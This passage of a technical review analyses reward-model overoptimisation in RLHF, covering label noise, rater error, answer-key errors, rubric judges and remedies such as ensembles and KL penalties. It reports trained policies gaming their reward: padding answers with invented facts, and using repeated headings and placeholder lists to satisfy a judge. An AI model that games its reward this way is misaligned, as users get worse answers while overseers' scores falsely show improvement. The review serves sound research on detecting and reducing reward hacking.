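The starting policy was LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It wrote two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, and raters chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model of the same size on these choices, then optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n answers. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the policy's answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 new instructions.

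They compared three sets of raters.

| Raters | Variability | Win rate as optimisation increased |
|---|---|---|
| 16 crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated raters, with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Rose, then fell |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 0.10 | Did not fall |

Variability here is how often one label disagrees with the majority of three others for the same pair. The 13 simulated raters were GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 with various prompts, including one with instructions to prefer long answers and one with instructions to prefer short ones. The GPT-4 rater in the last row always used the same prompt, with random sampling switched off.

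With human and noisy simulated labels, PPO gave its best results after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n did best at around n = 16. With the single GPT-4 rater, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but people preferred the PPO policy. A developer who relied on that simulation would have optimised for far too long. It is unclear how far the human win rate fell for best-of-n, because the paper lists about 51% for both n = 16 and n = 1,024. These may be the same run under two names.

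The simulated pool differs from the single GPT-4 rater by having many raters and flipped labels. Dubois and colleagues tested these two differences separately, using only best-of-n. Without flipped labels, the win rate kept rising for both the pool and the single rater. With flipped labels, quality seemed to fall even with the single rater, and it fell most with the pool. Dubois and colleagues concluded that label noise accounts for most of the overoptimisation in the simulator.

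Random flips count as fitting error in the three-part identity, so the extra fitting error from noise was enough in this experiment to turn a rising curve into a falling one. For human labels, Dubois's team suggests only that variability explains part of the decline.

### Whether the simulated noise resembles human noise

The noisy simulated raters were less consistent than the people they were meant to imitate, with a variability of 0.43 compared with 0.35. If every pair were equally hard, about 35% of the simulated labels would go against the group's usual verdict, compared with about 27% of the human ones. Noise quickly reduces the information in a label, so 10,000 simulated labels would carry less than half as much information as 10,000 human ones. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the effect of human inconsistency.

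Dubois's team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimisation. The rate is therefore not an independent estimate of how often people make mistakes. This is a sensible way to build a simulator that has to reproduce a known effect, but because the simulator was tuned to reproduce the human curve, it is weak evidence about what caused that curve.

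The result at a 17.5% flip rate may count against the noise explanation. Without flips, the pool's variability was 0.26, which corresponds to about 20% of labels going against the usual verdict. Flipping 17.5% of labels at random raises this to about 30%, slightly above the human figure. If the team tested the flip rates on the pool, as seems likely, then simulated raters who were no more consistent than people produced no decline, while human raters produced one. Random noise alone would not explain that difference. Human mistakes may do more damage because they cluster on hard pairs, whereas uniform flips are spread evenly across all pairs.

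For each curve, the same kind of rater also provided both the training labels and the final scores. People judged the policy trained on human labels, the pool (without flips) judged the policy trained on the pool's labels, and GPT-4 judged the policy trained on GPT-4's labels. All three curves therefore measure quality by the rater target h, so a mistake that the raters share cannot lower any of them.

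The human and simulated raters did share some tastes. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%, and both favoured lists. With human labels, 40 steps of PPO lengthened the average answer from 278 characters to 683. Some of the extra text was invented. When asked who made Berlin, the starting policy answered only that the German people did. A policy trained on simulated labels gave a long history in which the Tubal and Jabal tribes arrive around 2300 BC and the Romans later conquer the city. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether training improved accuracy at all.

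One small test did use a different judge. People compared policies trained on each kind of label with Davinci003, with these results:

| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |

PPO on noisy simulated labels had raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to the simulated raters, but people saw no improvement. Although flipped labels can make a policy worse, they can't explain why the simulated raters and people disagreed about the same policy. If we take people's judgement as true quality, this disagreement is rater error, and it accounts for the whole apparent gain.

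People judged the GPT-4-trained policy at only one point, after 30 steps, so the study doesn't show whether they would have seen its quality fall later while GPT-4's verdicts on it kept improving.

### Overoptimisation with noise-free labels

If noisy labels were necessary for overoptimisation, perfectly consistent labels should prevent it. In the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, they did not.

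The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from an earlier project that trained on human preferences. Gao's team used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers written by the starting policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also tried drawing each label at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but this gave noisier results.

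The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve is the d(a − b·d) given earlier, with d the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is:

gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) differ between the two methods. A larger a makes the score climb faster at first, and a larger b makes the decline start earlier.

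Because log d grows more slowly than d, the gold score declines more gradually under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d, and returns to its starting value at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very near the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without this flaw, but these either predicted results at larger distances less well or needed another constant.

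They connect the two constants to the Goodhart effects described earlier. The reward model's own score rises roughly in proportion to d. With the regressional effect alone, the gold score would also rise in a straight line, but less steeply, so they measure that effect by the difference between the two slopes. The constant b bends the gold curve downwards, and they attribute it mostly to the extremal effect, which is failure on unfamiliar outputs.

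Under both methods, *b* fell smoothly as the reward models grew, which Gao's team interprets as greater robustness. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fit reward models of every size. On this reading, a larger reward model mainly delays the decline and does little to make the early gains steeper.

This reading is plausible, but the curves don't establish it. In best-of-n, the same starting policy wrote the candidates and the training pairs, so the winning answers are rare in the training distribution but still within it. The 90,000 training pairs contain 180,000 answers, so about 180 of them should rank in the top thousandth for their prompts, which is roughly where the winner of best-of-1,000 lies. Only about three should rank as high as the winner of best-of-60,000. Because the data thin out gradually as n grows, whether the resulting error counts as fitting or extrapolation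 depends on how many training answers one requires before calling a region covered.

The amount of data mattered a great deal even without noise. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

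An experiment that treats a gold model as the truth can't measure the gold model's own mistakes. For example, Gao's team used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model ranked a sponge highest, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in, and had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would call it a mistake to score the pothole above the sponge, but the experiment defines the gold model's scores as correct.

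### Why the two studies may disagree

AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 rater was nearly consistent and produced no decline, while the gold model was perfectly consistent and produced one. The studies differ in several other ways.

| | AlpacaFarm with one GPT-4 rater | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7 billion parameters | 1.2 billion in most runs |
| Reward model | 7 billion parameters | 3 million to 3 billion |
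| Training comparisons | About 10,000 | Up to 90,000 |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 1,024 (5.9 nats) | 60,000 (10 nats) |
| Measure of quality | Win rate according to GPT-4 | Average gold score |

Without noise, the decline in AlpacaFarm might still have appeared at a larger n. Larger reward models had a smaller b in Gao's experiments, and AlpacaFarm's reward model was more than twice the size of Gao's largest, so its peak could lie beyond n = 1,024. In that case, noise would bring the decline forward without being necessary for it. However, AlpacaFarm also had a ninth as much data, which should have made the peak come sooner, and no formula covers both differences.

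The measure of quality could also matter, because a win rate is the share of answers that beat the reference, regardless of how bad the rest are. Suppose further optimisation lifts 5% of answers from just below the reference to just above it, a gain of 0.1 each, and turns another 2% that were already losing into nonsense, a loss of 3 each. The win rate rises by 5 points while the average score falls by 0.055. This decline would appear in Gao's average scores but not in AlpacaFarm's win rates. AlpacaFarm's win rates also have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so a small decline would be hard to see.

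GPT-4's preferences may also have been unusually easy to learn. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a reward model can easily imitate a rater with little variability, and using one fixed prompt may lead GPT-4 to rely on a few simple features. This explanation is less convincing for Gao's results, because the gold model was a reward model of the same general design as the models trained to imitate it.

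Alternatively, noise may have made AlpacaFarm's dataset too small in effect. By the same variability figures, 10,000 labels would be equivalent to about 7,000 noise-free ones if they came from the GPT-4 rater, 2,000 if they came from people and 1,000 if they came from the noisy pool. In Gao's experiments, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 labels. The human and noisy-pool datasets, which led to a decline, would therefore be near or below that threshold, while the GPT-4 dataset, which did not, would be well above it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the threshold comes from different models and a different labeller. The explanation also doesn't account for the pool with 17.5% flips, which produced no decline even though its labels would be equivalent to only about 1,500 noise-free ones.

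Neither paper tests any of these explanations. Dubois's ablation varied the flip rate but not the number of labels, so it cannot show whether more labels of the same quality would have removed the decline. The two results are compatible if noise, a small model or limited data can each make a reward model inaccurate enough to overoptimise. They conflict only with the stronger claim that overoptimisation requires noisy labels.

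### Training on wrong answers without a reward model

In mathematics and coding, developers can skip the reward model. A program compares the policy's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. No model has to be fitted to scores, and the key applies to whatever the policy writes, so mistakes in the key reach the policy directly. Two studies from 2026 deliberately put wrong answers into the key and reached different conclusions about how much harm those answers do.

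Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with a dataset that earlier researchers had used as an example of entirely wrong answers. They checked 20 of the answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key. For others, the checking program had failed to match the same answer in a different format. With help from GPT-5 Pro and some checking by hand, they removed 16% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. They then checked 100 of these and found no right answers.

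They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using answer keys with different proportions of wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a clean key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the gap kept growing, reaching 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. Zhu and Kang conclude that there is no safe noise rate. The steady decline is better evidence for this than the 1.5-point drop alone, because each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 2 points even on MATH-500, their largest test at 500 problems.

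Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. To create a wrong reference answer for a problem, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used the most common wrong one. With up to 30% of the reference answers wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with correct answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong, while Llama models, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, did worse once 50% were wrong.

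The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a small loss. Zhu and Kang measure the loss relative to clean training, while Rahman and colleagues often report whether the model still improves on its starting point. If clean training added 30 points and noisy training added 25, one team could report a 5-point loss and the other a 25-point gain.

Some of the answers Rahman's team counted as wrong may also have been right. The team identified them with a checking program and the original answer key, the same combination that mislabelled many correct answers in the dataset Zhu and Kang cleaned. If 16% of the answers counted as wrong were correct, a nominal noise rate of 30% would actually be about 25%. This would make noise look less harmful than it is, but the correction is too small to explain Qwen's tolerance of 70% noise.

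The model's existing knowledge probably matters more. In Rahman's experiments, a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from training on only eight problems, and a model trained on 2,048 problems was no better at the same stage. If eight problems are enough, 2,048 problems with 30% wrong answers still include more than 1,400 useful ones. The training may mostly be bringing out skills that the model learned earlier, in which case it has little left to learn from the answer key.

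The Llama models, which had less relevant training, behaved differently. In mathematics, their training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise rate, so they evidently learned wrong answers as easily as right ones. When Rahman's team gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, it improved even with 70% of the answer key wrong. Prior training cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because Zhu and Kang also used a Qwen mathematics model and still found a steady loss.

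The kind of wrong answer also matters. Both teams used wrong answers generated by a model, so the policy was already likely to produce them. In Zhu and Kang's study, the average training reward was 149% higher with an entirely wrong answer key than with a clean one, because the policy could get reward by repeating its own mistakes. These wrong answers resemble mistakes that raters share more than lapses of attention, since the same model will often give the same answer when asked again.

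Random whole numbers did even more damage, and left accuracy below that of the untrained model. The policy would rarely match them, but a single chance match has a strong influence on it because this training method compares 16 answers to the same problem and rewards each relative to the group. The matching answer's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms when half the answers in the key were wrong, and none recovered the lost performance. One was designed to correct for noise, and they gave it the true noise rate. But it assumes that errors occur independently of the question, which is not true of a model's own mistakes.

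Naturally occurring errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

Wrong labels can therefore harm a policy without any fitting or extrapolation by a reward model. The size of the harm does not carry over to RLHF, because a wrong entry in an answer key affects the reward for one problem, while a wrong comparison affects a reward model's scores for many similar answers. Correct comparisons may outweigh the wrong one, but if there are few of them, the mistake may spread.

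### Rubrics and a judge that the policy learned to satisfy

Some developers use rubrics for the many tasks that have no answer key. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as giving the right age range for an injury or organising the answer clearly. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Nobody has to compare answers or fit a reward model to the comparisons.

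Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that overoptimisation occurs here too. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 other medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers. They used the grades from Sonnet, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much to run, as their measure of quality.

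Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

Almost all the disagreements were over criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected. At step 600 on the medical prompts, the training judge accepted 88% of the criteria, and the stronger judge rejected nearly half of those. Only 2.5% of the criteria were accepted by the stronger judge but rejected by the training judge. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion about organisation without adding much content. On the science prompts, every late answer reached the length limit.

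If we treat the training judge as the rater, its verdicts are the reward, so r̂ equals h apart from any randomness in its grading. The whole error is then h − q, which grew as the policy learned what the judge would accept. On this view, rater error can cause overoptimisation even without noisy labels or a reward model fitted to limited data. If we instead treat the judge as a reward model trained on other text, its failures on strange, repetitive answers count as extrapolation error. The experiment does not show which description is better.

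If Yang's team had also used the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, for the final evaluation, they would have seen steady improvement and missed the problem. AlpacaFarm's curve for the single GPT-4 rater does use the same judge for training and evaluation, so its lack of a decline is weak evidence that quality kept rising.

Omissions from the training rubrics may have contributed to the fall in the stronger judge's score, because physicians wrote the medical test criteria separately and could include things that the rubrics left out. These omissions do not explain the gap between the judges' scores, which widened from 29 to 44 points on the medical prompts, because the judges graded the same answers on the same criteria.

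The stronger judge is also a language model, and no person checked whether the late answers were worse. A growing penalty for long, repetitive answers could make one score fall while the other rises, though a constant bias in either judge could not. Nearly every result also comes from a single run, but the decline appeared in both subjects and at all three model sizes Yang's team tried, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

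The team also tested whether the policy was exploiting the fact that the criteria never changed. At each step, they removed a random half of each rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. The 8-billion-parameter policy's peak was about the same as with fixed rubrics on the medical prompts and slightly higher on science. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 2 points higher than with fixed rubrics on the medical prompts and 7 points higher on science. The science score still fell about 16 points from its peak, so fixed criteria explain only part of the decline.

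## Which remedy acts on which error

A developer with an overoptimised policy can pay for more labels, better raters or a larger reward model, or can restrict how the policy trains. The table shows how each option usually affects each source of error. Random labelling mistakes count mainly as fitting error, but they have their own column because some remedies reduce them without reducing the rest of the fitting error.

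| Remedy | Random mistakes | Shared mistakes | Fitting error | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Reduces | No effect | Reduces slowly | Little effect |
| Repeated labels on the same pairs | Reduces | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Expert or assisted raters | Usually reduces | Reduces, if they avoid the mistake | Little effect | No effect |
| Noise-robust loss | Reduces | No effect, or worse | Little effect | No effect |
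| Larger reward model | Little effect | No effect | Reduces | Some reduction |
| Ensemble of reward models | Some reduction | No effect | Reduces what varies between models | Reduces where models disagree |
| KL penalty | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, but weakly for common mistakes | Limits the harm | Limits the harm most |
| Fresh labels on the policy's outputs | Little effect | No effect, or worse | Reduces for current outputs | Reduces |
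| Checkable answers | Removes, if the key is right | Removes, if the key is right | Removes | Removes |

### Changing the labels

More labels reduce random mistakes and chance patterns because both average out across similar pairs. Repeating the labels on old pairs reduces only the random mistakes, and usually uses money less efficiently. Suppose raters flip 25% of labels and the developer can afford 3,000. Single labels on 3,000 pairs are worth about 750 error-free ones, by the (1 − 2ε)² factor used earlier. Majority votes of three on 1,000 pairs have an error rate of 16% and are worth only about 470. Some repeats are still worth buying because they show how often raters contradict each other.

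Using expert raters, or giving ordinary raters a fact-checking tool, can change the raters' judgments, but only on mistakes that the expertise or the tool exposes. It does not give the reward model more capacity or add new kinds of output to the data.

Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs reduce extrapolation error by adding those outputs to the training data. In the Atari games, raters kept labelling as the agent trained, so they marked down loopholes soon after the agent found them. Reweighting the old comparisons requires no new labels, but it works only if some of those comparisons resemble the new outputs.

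Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to update the reward model without new human labels. They drew ten outputs per instruction from a trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. When the largest group was big enough, they labelled one of its members as better than an output from outside it. They retrained the reward model on these synthetic comparisons and the original human ones, then trained a new policy. The new policy's win rate in human evaluation was 57.4%, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. The difference is probably within sampling error on 805 instructions. The method trains the reward model on new outputs without adding any human judgement of them, so if the policy gives the same wrong answer seven times out of ten, that answer can be labelled as the better one.

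When answers can be checked against a key, training doesn't need a reward model, so there is no fitting or extrapolation error. Mistakes in the key still affect the policy, though, and the key measures only part of an answer's quality.

### Losses that allow for flipped labels

A noise-robust loss tries to recover the raters' real preferences from labels that include random flips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the following loss for each comparison:

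loss = −log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with a = η / (1 − η)

Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and η is the developer's assumed flip rate. At η = 0, this is the usual loss. Otherwise, apart from a constant, it is the negative log probability that a rater who flips a fraction η of labels would give this label. Replacing P with 0.9P + 0.05, as in the Atari study, is the same correction with η fixed at 5%.

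The new loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. If the chosen answer scores 5 points below the rejected one, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.99, so the label strongly influences the fit. With η = 20%, the slope of the new loss is 0.02.

Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random, trained reward models and used each to pick the best of 20 outputs. GPT-5 then compared the chosen output with an ordinary one from the starting policy. For summaries by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the new loss raised the win rate from 79.4% to 82.8% with no added flips, and from 69.1% to 77.5% with 40% of labels flipped. The gains on helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF were smaller, at 1.4 and 2.9 points respectively.

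The theory assumes that one answer in every pair is definitely better, and that raters choose the worse one less than half the time. Overestimating the flip rate is harmless if the first assumption holds, but not when careful raters have different tastes. If 80% of them prefer an answer and nobody makes a mistake, the correct score gap is 1.39. Assuming 10% flips raises the fitted gap to 1.95, and assuming 20% makes it grow without limit.

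A noise-robust loss can strengthen a shared mistake, which violates the second assumption because most labels on the pair are wrong. In the Linda example, 80% of raters prefer the answer with the logical error. With η = 20%, the loss treats the other 20% of labels as flipped and trains the reward model to predict that the wrong answer is certain to win.

Pan and colleagues allow the flip rate to vary between examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled answers with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning, and excludes a chosen fraction of the labels, starting with the worst matches. They flipped labels in the training data and tested on unmodified labels. Mean squared error was 0.063 on HelpSteer and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.083 and 0.089 for ordinary training. The best earlier methods of handling noise reached 0.066 and 0.062, so only a small part of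 the gain over ordinary training is specific to SelectiveRM. The best fraction to exclude is roughly the noise rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

SelectiveRM relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a systematic pattern could make it fail. A mistake that raters share has such a pattern. If raters nearly always prefer confidently wrong answers, the few labels that reject those answers will look like the noise.

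### Larger models and ensembles

A larger reward model can represent distinctions that a smaller one approximates with length or style. It may also draw on broader knowledge when it scores unfamiliar outputs. But increasing the model's size doesn't correct a mistake that the labels consistently support, and the larger model may learn that mistake more exactly.

Changing a reward model's structure can also reduce fitting error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that calculates each score from a small number of non-negative factors, most of which get little or no weight. With 40% of labels flipped, this improved accuracy by up to 16.7% over an ordinary model.

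Their results also indicate that much of the ordinary model's length bias was probably fitting error. On test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for theirs. Their model was more accurate on held-out labels from the training source, at 74.2% compared with 68.8%. If the raters had wanted all that extra length, a model that gave length less weight should have been less accurate on these labels.

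Ensembles act on errors that differ between models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses five reward models trained on the same comparisons, differing only in random seed. It tests three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplies the labels, and one version of the experiment flips 25% of them.

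| Best-of-n, up to n = 12,500 | No flips | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | No decline | Declined |
| Lowest score | No decline | No decline |
| Average minus variance penalty | No decline | No decline |
| Final gold score compared with single models | Up to about 30% higher | Up to about 75% higher |

The percentages depend on where the score's zero lies, so whether there was a decline is better evidence. Random flips evidently made it more important to distrust scores that the models disagreed on.

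The ensemble could not cancel out the flipped labels, because all five models trained on the same ones. It probably helped because models with different seeds learn different accidental patterns from the same noise. Consistent with this, the variance between the models started much higher with flipped labels. It then grew about 2.5 times when PPO trained the policy on the average score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

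Under PPO, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with little loss of quality. With a single reward model and 25% of labels flipped, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell noticeably.

Like other gold-model experiments, these could not test shared rater mistakes. Suppose three reward models score answer A from the earlier example at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, answer B at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and answer C at 0.5, 1.3 and 2.1. Taking the lowest score for each answer ranks B first and C last. The ensemble removes the extrapolation error, but the policy moves to B, the wrong answer that impresses the raters.

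Measuring disagreement between raters does not solve this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward both where the models disagree and where simulated annotators do, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small control tasks. The method assumes that large reward errors occur only where at least one kind of disagreement is high, but shared mistakes can be large where both are low.

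### Keeping the policy near the data

A KL penalty doesn't change the reward model's scores. It is most effective against overrated outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. In the example, a policy that always gave C would be 3.9 nats from the starting policy, which gave C only 2% of the time. A policy that always gave B would be only 0.97 nats away.

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts C's share at the optimum from 40% to 11%, but B's share rises from 38% to 46%. True quality improves from 0.30 to 0.46 even though rater error increases from 0.30 to 0.36. A stronger penalty can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't correct the raters' mistake.

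Distance from the starting policy is also only a rough guide to what the reward model's training data cover. The behaviour-supported method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* discourages outputs unlike those data more directly. Its reward model learns both to score answers and to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy writes a token that this model gives a probability below 0.0001, PPO's estimate of future reward drops to a fixed low value. Other tokens keep their ordinary estimates, so the policy can move far from its start as long as it avoids these improbable tokens.

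In tests with a gold model, quality kept rising at KL distances where policies with an ordinary KL penalty were already getting worse. Ensembles of four reward models still overoptimised under PPO because, according to the paper, all four can overrate the same unfamiliar outputs. Best-of-n draws its candidates from the starting policy, so it is less likely to produce such outputs, which may be why ensembles looked better in the earlier best-of-n tests.

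The experimenters then flipped 15% of the labels and trained a new reward model with 1.1 billion parameters. Every method reached a lower gold score than with clean labels, but the behaviour-supported policy still avoided overoptimisation and did better than the others. This fits the division between errors, because keeping outputs familiar limits extrapolation error but doesn't stop the flipped labels from making the scores of familiar outputs less accurate.

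A further test replaced the gold model with ordinary UltraFeedback labels and used GPT-4o as the final judge. The policy trained with plain PPO beat the starting policy in 51% of comparisons after 79 steps and 47% after 158. The behaviour-supported policy won 58% and 62% at the same steps. The UltraFeedback labels also came from a language model, so the test could easily miss a bias shared by that model and GPT-4o.

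### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often subtract a known bias from the score, for example by taking off points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that training may then exploit a different bias.

Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 for extra length and 0.6 for a confident tone. A long, hedged answer scores 1.0 and a short, confident one scores 0.6. Removing the length bonus lowers the hedged answer's score to 0 and leaves the confident answer's at 0.6. At β = 0.2, training with the bonus multiplies the odds of the hedged answer over the confident one by about 7, while training without it multiplies the odds of the confident answer over the hedged one by about 20.

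Lamparth's team found a similar effect in a real training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, with and without a penalty for each token, using four random seeds per setting. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
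| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels after training, so the penalty caused both to change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models score confident answers higher and that a length penalty discourages hedging. Some of the lost accuracy could also come directly from brevity, if the policy had less room to work out an answer.

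A fixed test set cannot rule out this problem, even if we know the true quality of every answer in it. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test results. After training, one policy improves, and another improves but picks up a new bias. A third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the correction removed something useful.

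An experimenter can distinguish these cases by comparing the outputs of policies trained with and without the correction, provided they measure true quality and the features that might change. Lamparth's team surveyed 30 published corrections, and the evidence reported for each was insufficient to distinguish the cases.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Fresh labels can make a policy worse if the error comes from the raters. Suppose the raters in the A, B and C example score the wrong but confident answer B at 1.2 instead of 0.8, so that they prefer it to the correct answer A. The reward model's scores are unchanged, so the optimum at β = 0.1 is still 22% A, 38% B and 40% C.

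Suppose the developer attributes the error to extrapolation and collects fresh labels from the same raters until the reward model matches them exactly. C disappears, but B rises to 82% and A falls to 18%. The raters' average score for the policy rises from 0.76 to 1.16, so they would judge the project a success, even though the policy's true quality falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

Hiring experts is the wrong remedy when the reward model fails on outputs that nobody has compared. In the original example, suppose experts remove the raters' mistake about B but the model's other errors stay the same. At β = 0.1, B almost disappears, C rises from 40% to 65% of outputs, and true quality improves from 0.30 to 0.48. At β = 0.05, true quality improves only from 0.20 to 0.21, because the policy produces C almost every time with or without the experts.

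The behaviour-supported experiments show the same limit in language models. Their main tests used gold labels, so there was no rater error. Averaged over three training runs, the reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the policy's answer was familiar and 60% when it was unfamiliar. Perfect labels on the training outputs did not make the model reliable on unfamiliar ones, though the unfamiliar pairs may also have been harder to judge for other reasons.

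### An audit of one trained policy

A developer can use four measurements to get a fair idea of which error dominates. The table shows them for the original example after training, when the policy gives 20% A, 40% B and 40% C.

| Measurement | What it estimates | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy on the old kinds of pair | Fitting error on the training distribution, mixed with noise in the test labels | 45%, when a perfect fit would get 55% |
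| New labels from the same raters on the policy's outputs | Fitting plus extrapolation error: average r̂ minus average h | 1.10 − 0.60 = 0.50 |
| Expert judgement of the same outputs | Rater error: average h minus average q | 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32 |
| A second reward model trained on separate data | The part of r̂ − h that depends on the training sample | 1.10 − 0.98 = 0.12 |

The held-out pairs compare only A with B, since C is absent from the data. The raters prefer A by 0.2, so they choose it 55% of the time. The reward model always ranks B higher, so it agrees with 45% of the labels. This would look much like random labelling to a developer who didn't know that the highest possible accuracy is 55%. Repeated labels reveal that limit, but it takes about 400 to put a 55% preference two standard errors above an even split.

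New labels on the policy's outputs show that raters choose C over A only 31% of the time, while the reward model predicts 60%. A next-token model like the one in the behaviour-supported method can help divide the 0.50 of error between fitting and extrapolation. If it marks C as unfamiliar, 0.06 comes from fitting and 0.44 from extrapolation, as before.

The experts have to judge the same outputs as the raters, without seeing the raters' verdicts. If the experts also overrated B, by 0.3, the measured rater error would be 0.20 instead of 0.32.

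The second reward model should learn from different comparisons by the same raters, since new raters would introduce other differences. Suppose it scores A at 1.0, B at 0.85 and C at 1.1. Its average for the policy is 0.98, so only 0.12 of the original model's 0.50 error comes from the particular comparisons it was trained on. More comparisons of the same kind are unlikely to remove much of the other 0.38. Most of it comes from C, which both models overrate.

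All these scores must be on the same scale, but setting their averages to zero at the starting policy would again hide most of the rater error. Including a reference answer of known quality in every set of judgements avoids this. With A as the reference, rater error is correctly 0.32, but r̂ − h becomes 0.60, because the reward model underrates A by 0.1 and the adjustment therefore adds 0.1 to all its scores.

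The largest error term does not always indicate the best remedy, as the earlier corrections to this example showed. A developer can check for this with little effort by storing many candidate outputs, replacing the scores the audit found wrong, and seeing which candidates then rank highest. After applying a remedy, the developer should repeat the audit on the new policy's outputs. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend recording the length, confidence and sycophancy of these outputs, and testing the remedy with at least two starting policies.
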